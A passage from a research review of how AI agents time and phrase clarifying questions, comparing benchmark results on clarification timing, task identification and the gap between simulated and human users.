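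| Missing information | No answer | Answer at 10% | Answer at 30% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 70% | Answer at 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
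| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task benefited nearly as much as agents that knew it from the start. Learning it at 30% gave a quarter of the full benefit, and learning it at 70% gave none. Answers about inputs helped less when given early, but their benefit declined more slowly. The benchmark can't show how much learning the constraints helps, because agents failed almost as often when they were given the constraints as when they weren't.

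The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the figures don't support it. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals, inputs and constraints still beat no answer by 12 to 25 points when they came 90% of the way through the task. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals did as well as no answer, and only late answers about inputs did clearly worse, by two or three cases out of 28.

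Code repair may be more forgiving because an agent can rewrite a patch and run the tests again. Part of the flatness is an artefact, because when a model needed only one action with complete instructions, all five insertion points fall on that action. The samples are also small, with 18 cases for the MCP-Atlas goal figures and 24 for the SWE-Bench Pro input figures. In those SWE-Bench Pro cases, agents that received the answer at 10% did better than agents that had it from the start.

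In the 300 sessions where agents could ask questions on their own initiative, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window. However, that window comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where success was so low that the timing of an answer about the goal made no measurable difference. Still, halfway through seems late to ask what the user wants.

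A model that learned to ask in question answering might do better on this point, since it practised asking before doing anything else. But it would have had no practice with gaps in information that appear during the work. LHAW and the studies built on it don't test those either, because every gap is in the first instruction. Pu and colleagues leave the study of gaps in the working environment to future research.

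### Finding out which task the user means

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the conversation that settles what to do from the work that follows. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models step-by-step decisions made with only a partial view of the situation. Here the hidden part is the task the user wants and how much of it they have worked out or are ready to reveal. The model sees only the conversation. On each turn it can reply, which may draw out more of the hidden part, or stop talking and start work. A good policy is to keep asking until the likely benefit of another reply no longer justifies the delay.

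The experiments cover three settings: buying a product on Amazon, producing professional documents (GDPval), and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). A simulated user opens with a request at one of three levels of detail. When the product is a toy excavator, the vaguest request is "I need something to keep him busy". After every turn, in a separate thread, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. The conversation ends when the model decides to begin the task, and the experiments don't test whether it could do it.

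Given the vaguest requests, 14 models ranked the right task first an average of 22% of the time in shopping, 28% on GDPval and 32% on Terminal-Bench, compared with about 7% for guessing. The best single result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61% on Terminal-Bench.

These are the section's most encouraging results about transfer. Models that started work early in one setting also did so in the others (the rank correlations are at least 0.92). GPT-5.4 began after one or two turns in all three, and Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. Models that identified the task well in one setting also tended to do so elsewhere, even after Dai and colleagues controlled for the models' general ability at each kind of work. Every setting here was the same kind of chat, so these results fit with LHAW's uneven ask rates if the form of interaction matters more than the subject. But the habit isn't fixed, since GPT-5.4 talked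 for about ten turns when the shopping requests were more concrete.

In a small test with concrete requests for five products, people found the right product in 48% of 50 sessions. The best model, GLM-5.1, found it 37% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's abstract compares the 48% with the models' 22% to 32%, but those scores come from the vaguest requests. In a more informative follow-up, the models read transcripts of the human conversations and then chose a product, and their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusion from good questions and answers, so their weakness was in asking questions.

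Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. The reward rises with the position r of the right task in the model's final ranking (1 for the top, 0 for the bottom) and falls with the number of turns T:

reward = 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

These constants were used for evaluation, and training used different ones. Under the evaluation constants, moving the right task up one place among the 15 adds 0.107 to the score, so a further turn raises the score if it moves the task up by more than about a fifth of a place on average. That penalty per turn suits a chat with a shopper but is probably too low for interrupting someone at work.

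| Qwen3.5-9B on new shopping requests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right task ranked top | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Average number of turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

Training reduced the model's misplaced confidence more than it helped the model find the right product. Conversations also reduced the model's uncertainty less than they had before training, so it doesn't seem to have learned to ask much more informative questions. Doubting a wrong guess is still useful to an agent about to take actions with serious consequences, as long as the doubt leads it to ask a question.

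Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether any of this carries over to professional documents or command-line work. They trained only on shopping because of limited computing power, but testing the shopping-trained model in the other two settings would have needed no further training.

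## What simulated users leave out

When a trained model goes into use, both the task and the user change. In most of the tests so far, a language model or a program answered the model's questions, often the same one that had answered them in training. In AskBench, one Qwen3 model plays the user, sets the rewards and grades the tests. Under those conditions, a good score on a new type of task shows that the behaviour works on new tasks with the simulated user from training.

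### A user who knows everything and never tires

The usual simulated user knows the full request from the beginning. It tells the truth, wants the same thing throughout, and loses nothing by answering. Each of these traits could teach a habit that doesn't suit real people:

- Because the simulated user can answer any sensible question, the model has little reason to consider whether a person could. A manager who asks for March revenue may not know which column the accountants use.
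- Because its replies are truthful and consistent, the model can accept them without checking them against what the user said before.
- Because replies cost little or nothing, the model can keep asking, as Ghoroghchian and colleagues' trained model did.
- Because some simulated users, such as AskBench's, volunteer nothing, a model could learn to extract details one at a time when a person would have given several in one sentence.

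*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to help customers. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

People are sometimes more helpful than simulated users, as in UserRL's guessing game. In the interactive visual worlds of *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people mostly worked in silence, while simulated users spoke and replied much more often and frequently described their next action.

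### Changing the simulator or the judge

Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk three times, each time with a different model as the simulated user. All three simulators had the same information about what the user meant. The false-alarm rates, d' and c are calculated from the published results on PACIFIC. The last column shows the word overlap with the correct answer on requests where the model asked a clarifying question.

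| Simulated user | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | −0.25 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85.6% | 22.0% | 1.83 | −0.15 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.2% | 13.0% | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.536 |

The 7-billion-parameter simulator, no bigger than the model in training, worked as well as GPT-4o. With the smallest simulator, the trained model was less likely to ask questions and worse at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. In one case, the model asked which expense the user meant, and the small simulator replied "Research and development" when the user meant selling and administrative costs. A wrong reply like this can cause training to penalize a good question instead of rewarding it.

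If the simulator also changed at test time, wrong replies could explain part of the drop in the answer score, but not the drop in the hit rate, because the model decides whether to ask its first question before it gets any reply.

So the method needs a simulator that answers correctly, and it doesn't much matter which one. But the three simulators differed in competence, not manner, since they all had the same instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested noisier or human replies.

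Zhao and colleagues ran similar checks on AskBench. With a different judge, gpt-oss-120b, their model still scored 0.645 on a composite measure, against 0.424 for the untrained model, so the whole gain is unlikely to come from fitting one judge's scoring. But the reward also depends on scores for individual questions, and the judges of the 50 sampled dialogues often disagreed on those.

Two other models, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, also played the user in the same 50 dialogues. Their replies were about equally close in meaning to a reference text (a similarity of roughly 0.65) and preserved numbers about equally well (0.69 to 0.71). This shows that different language models give similar replies when they follow the same instructions, but not how well the trained model would do with a user who behaves differently.

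### People writing documents

Wu and colleagues tested their training with 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, assigning each one a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic, answered a few questions about it to form a rough idea of what they wanted, and then talked with an anonymous assistant for at least eight turns. The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B without this training, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Participants rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

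Users rated documents written with the trained model 8.50 on average. Among these users, 56.9% rated their document very good (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. The abstract's "17.6% increase in user satisfaction" seems to be this difference in percentage points. Of the trained model's users, 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% of the untrained model's users.

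These percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. If those were the group sizes, the difference in very good documents could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.055), while the difference in engagement is less likely to be (p ≈ 0.02). In simulation, the same kind of training doubled the judge's interactivity rating for documents, from 46 to 92 out of 100. The measures differ, but the benefit seems smaller with people.

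Users of the trained model also finished 10.4% faster than users of the untrained model, saving about three minutes in a typical 28-minute session. They finished 15.6% faster than users of the prompted model, which implies that the prompt made people about 6% slower than no prompt at all. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over", and one user of the trained model had to repeat information they had already given, so in both cases the assistant asked but failed to use the reply.

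Wu and colleagues trained their models on three kinds of work, including writing documents. The study therefore tests whether the training carries over from simulated users to people, and it provides modest evidence that it does. It provides little evidence on whether the training carries over to a new type of task.

### Users who answer badly

A user's reply may not settle the question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question and six versions of the user's reply. The assistant should answer after a clear reply, which provides the information, or a refusal, which tells it to proceed without the information. It should ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, because the question is still open. Since the replies are fixed in advance, the benchmark tests a model's decision to ask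 but not the effect of its own questions.

The table shows how often some of the ten models asked again, calculated from the accuracy for each type of user. Values should be high in the first three columns and low in the last two.

| Model | After a vague reply | After an off-topic reply | After a contradictory reply | After a clear reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 96.1% | 91.9% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
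| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 94.5% | 97.4% | 51.3% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% | 82.0% | 30.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.7% | 78.9% | 72.5% | 6.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 3.4% | 27.1% |

The smallest Qwen model asks too little, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly make the opposite mistake and ask again after the user has answered clearly or refused. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models consistently ask too little therefore doesn't fit all of them. CIGAsk and Zhao and colleagues' models both start from the smallest Qwen. Their training would presumably make it ask more often, but nobody has tested whether it would also learn to stop after a refusal.

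The paper also reports that accuracy falls sharply as conversations go on, but much of the drop seems to come from the scoring. For all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within a point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by accuracy after the user's reply, as would be expected if a conversation counts as correct only when every decision so far was correct. Such a score cannot rise over a fixed set of conversations.

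Luo and colleagues' remedy, ClarifyAgent, uses prompts to split the decision into steps, one of which is to guess the type of user. It raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 57.9% to 88.0%. But it chooses from the same six types that the benchmark simulates, so the gain could be much smaller with people who fit none of them. INTENT-SIM, which simulates several possible users, scored 61.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 71.2% when no method was used.

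### Users who lose patience or change their minds

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumptions that the user has unlimited patience and that the goal stays fixed. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, gives each simulated user a patience budget. A clarifying question uses some of it, and a proposal the user rejects uses more. Once the budget is too low, the agent has to act on what it knows.

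The user's goal can change when their patience runs low or when a question makes them reconsider. For example, if an agent asks what colour of jacket the user wants, the user may start to want a different one. The user doesn't fully state the change, so the agent has to discover it. A program decides what the user reveals, and a language model only puts it into words, which should reduce the leaks that Ghoroghchian and colleagues found.

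The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to test seven published methods for asking questions, along with an agent that never asks. The tasks involved an online shop and customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Method | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Just Ask, a simple asking method | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
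| Best of the seven methods | 56.0% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Belief Graph, the worst of the seven | 45.6% | 62.3% | 51.1% |

Asking helped most in customer service, where a wrong action changes an order or a booking. When the goal changed in the retail tasks, the agent that never asked succeeded 33.3% of the time and the simple asking method 56.1%. In the online shop, Belief Graph did worse than never asking, although Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit of asking as consistent. Even the best of the seven drew out less than half of the hidden details in the shop.

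To check that such failures happen in practice, they analysed 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judge models strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what the user wanted. Those sessions took more tool calls and received lower scores. The mismatches may have caused both, but harder tasks could also explain them. The evidence that the simulated users are realistic is weaker. Judges could distinguish the five personalities by their messages alone, which shows that the personalities differ but not that they resemble real people.

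### The case for simulated users

The cost of human participants is a strong argument for simulation. CIGAsk trains for up to 300 steps, with 32 requests per step and five attempts per request, or up to 48,000 conversations. At the $10 per conversation that Wu and colleagues paid, this training would cost up to $480,000. Questions about a table take less time than writing a document, but even at $1 per conversation, a single run would cost up to $48,000. Simulation is also repeatable, which lets CLEAT replay the same conversation.

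Defenders can also point out that gains from training with one simulator often hold with another. MIMESIS reported this for nine unfamiliar simulated users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained with different simulators all did better than the untrained assistant.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, put this defence to the test with people. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant several times, changing only the simulator. One was a language model told to play a user. Another had learned from real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The judges' scores, out of 100, were:

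| User at test time | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user learned from real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second model of real users, new to all the assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one with every simulated user, including ones not used in its training. But when 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of real users 58.1% of the time. Gains that hold across simulated users are therefore poor evidence that people will benefit.

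This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, since they also trained with a role-playing model. But their reward was different and included success at the task, and their participants rated one assistant each, while Suh and colleagues had people choose between two at every turn. Neither study counted clarifying questions, so both test the training as a whole.

Using a larger model to play the user didn't produce a significantly better assistant. Starting conversations with real users' first messages and adding personalities each helped, but neither matched the simulator trained on real messages. On a benchmark of real requests, that simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and coding. Role-played users may therefore do less harm in coding, where a task often has a right answer. But in that benchmark the assistant writes only the last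 reply to a recorded conversation, so it never has to get missing requirements from the user.
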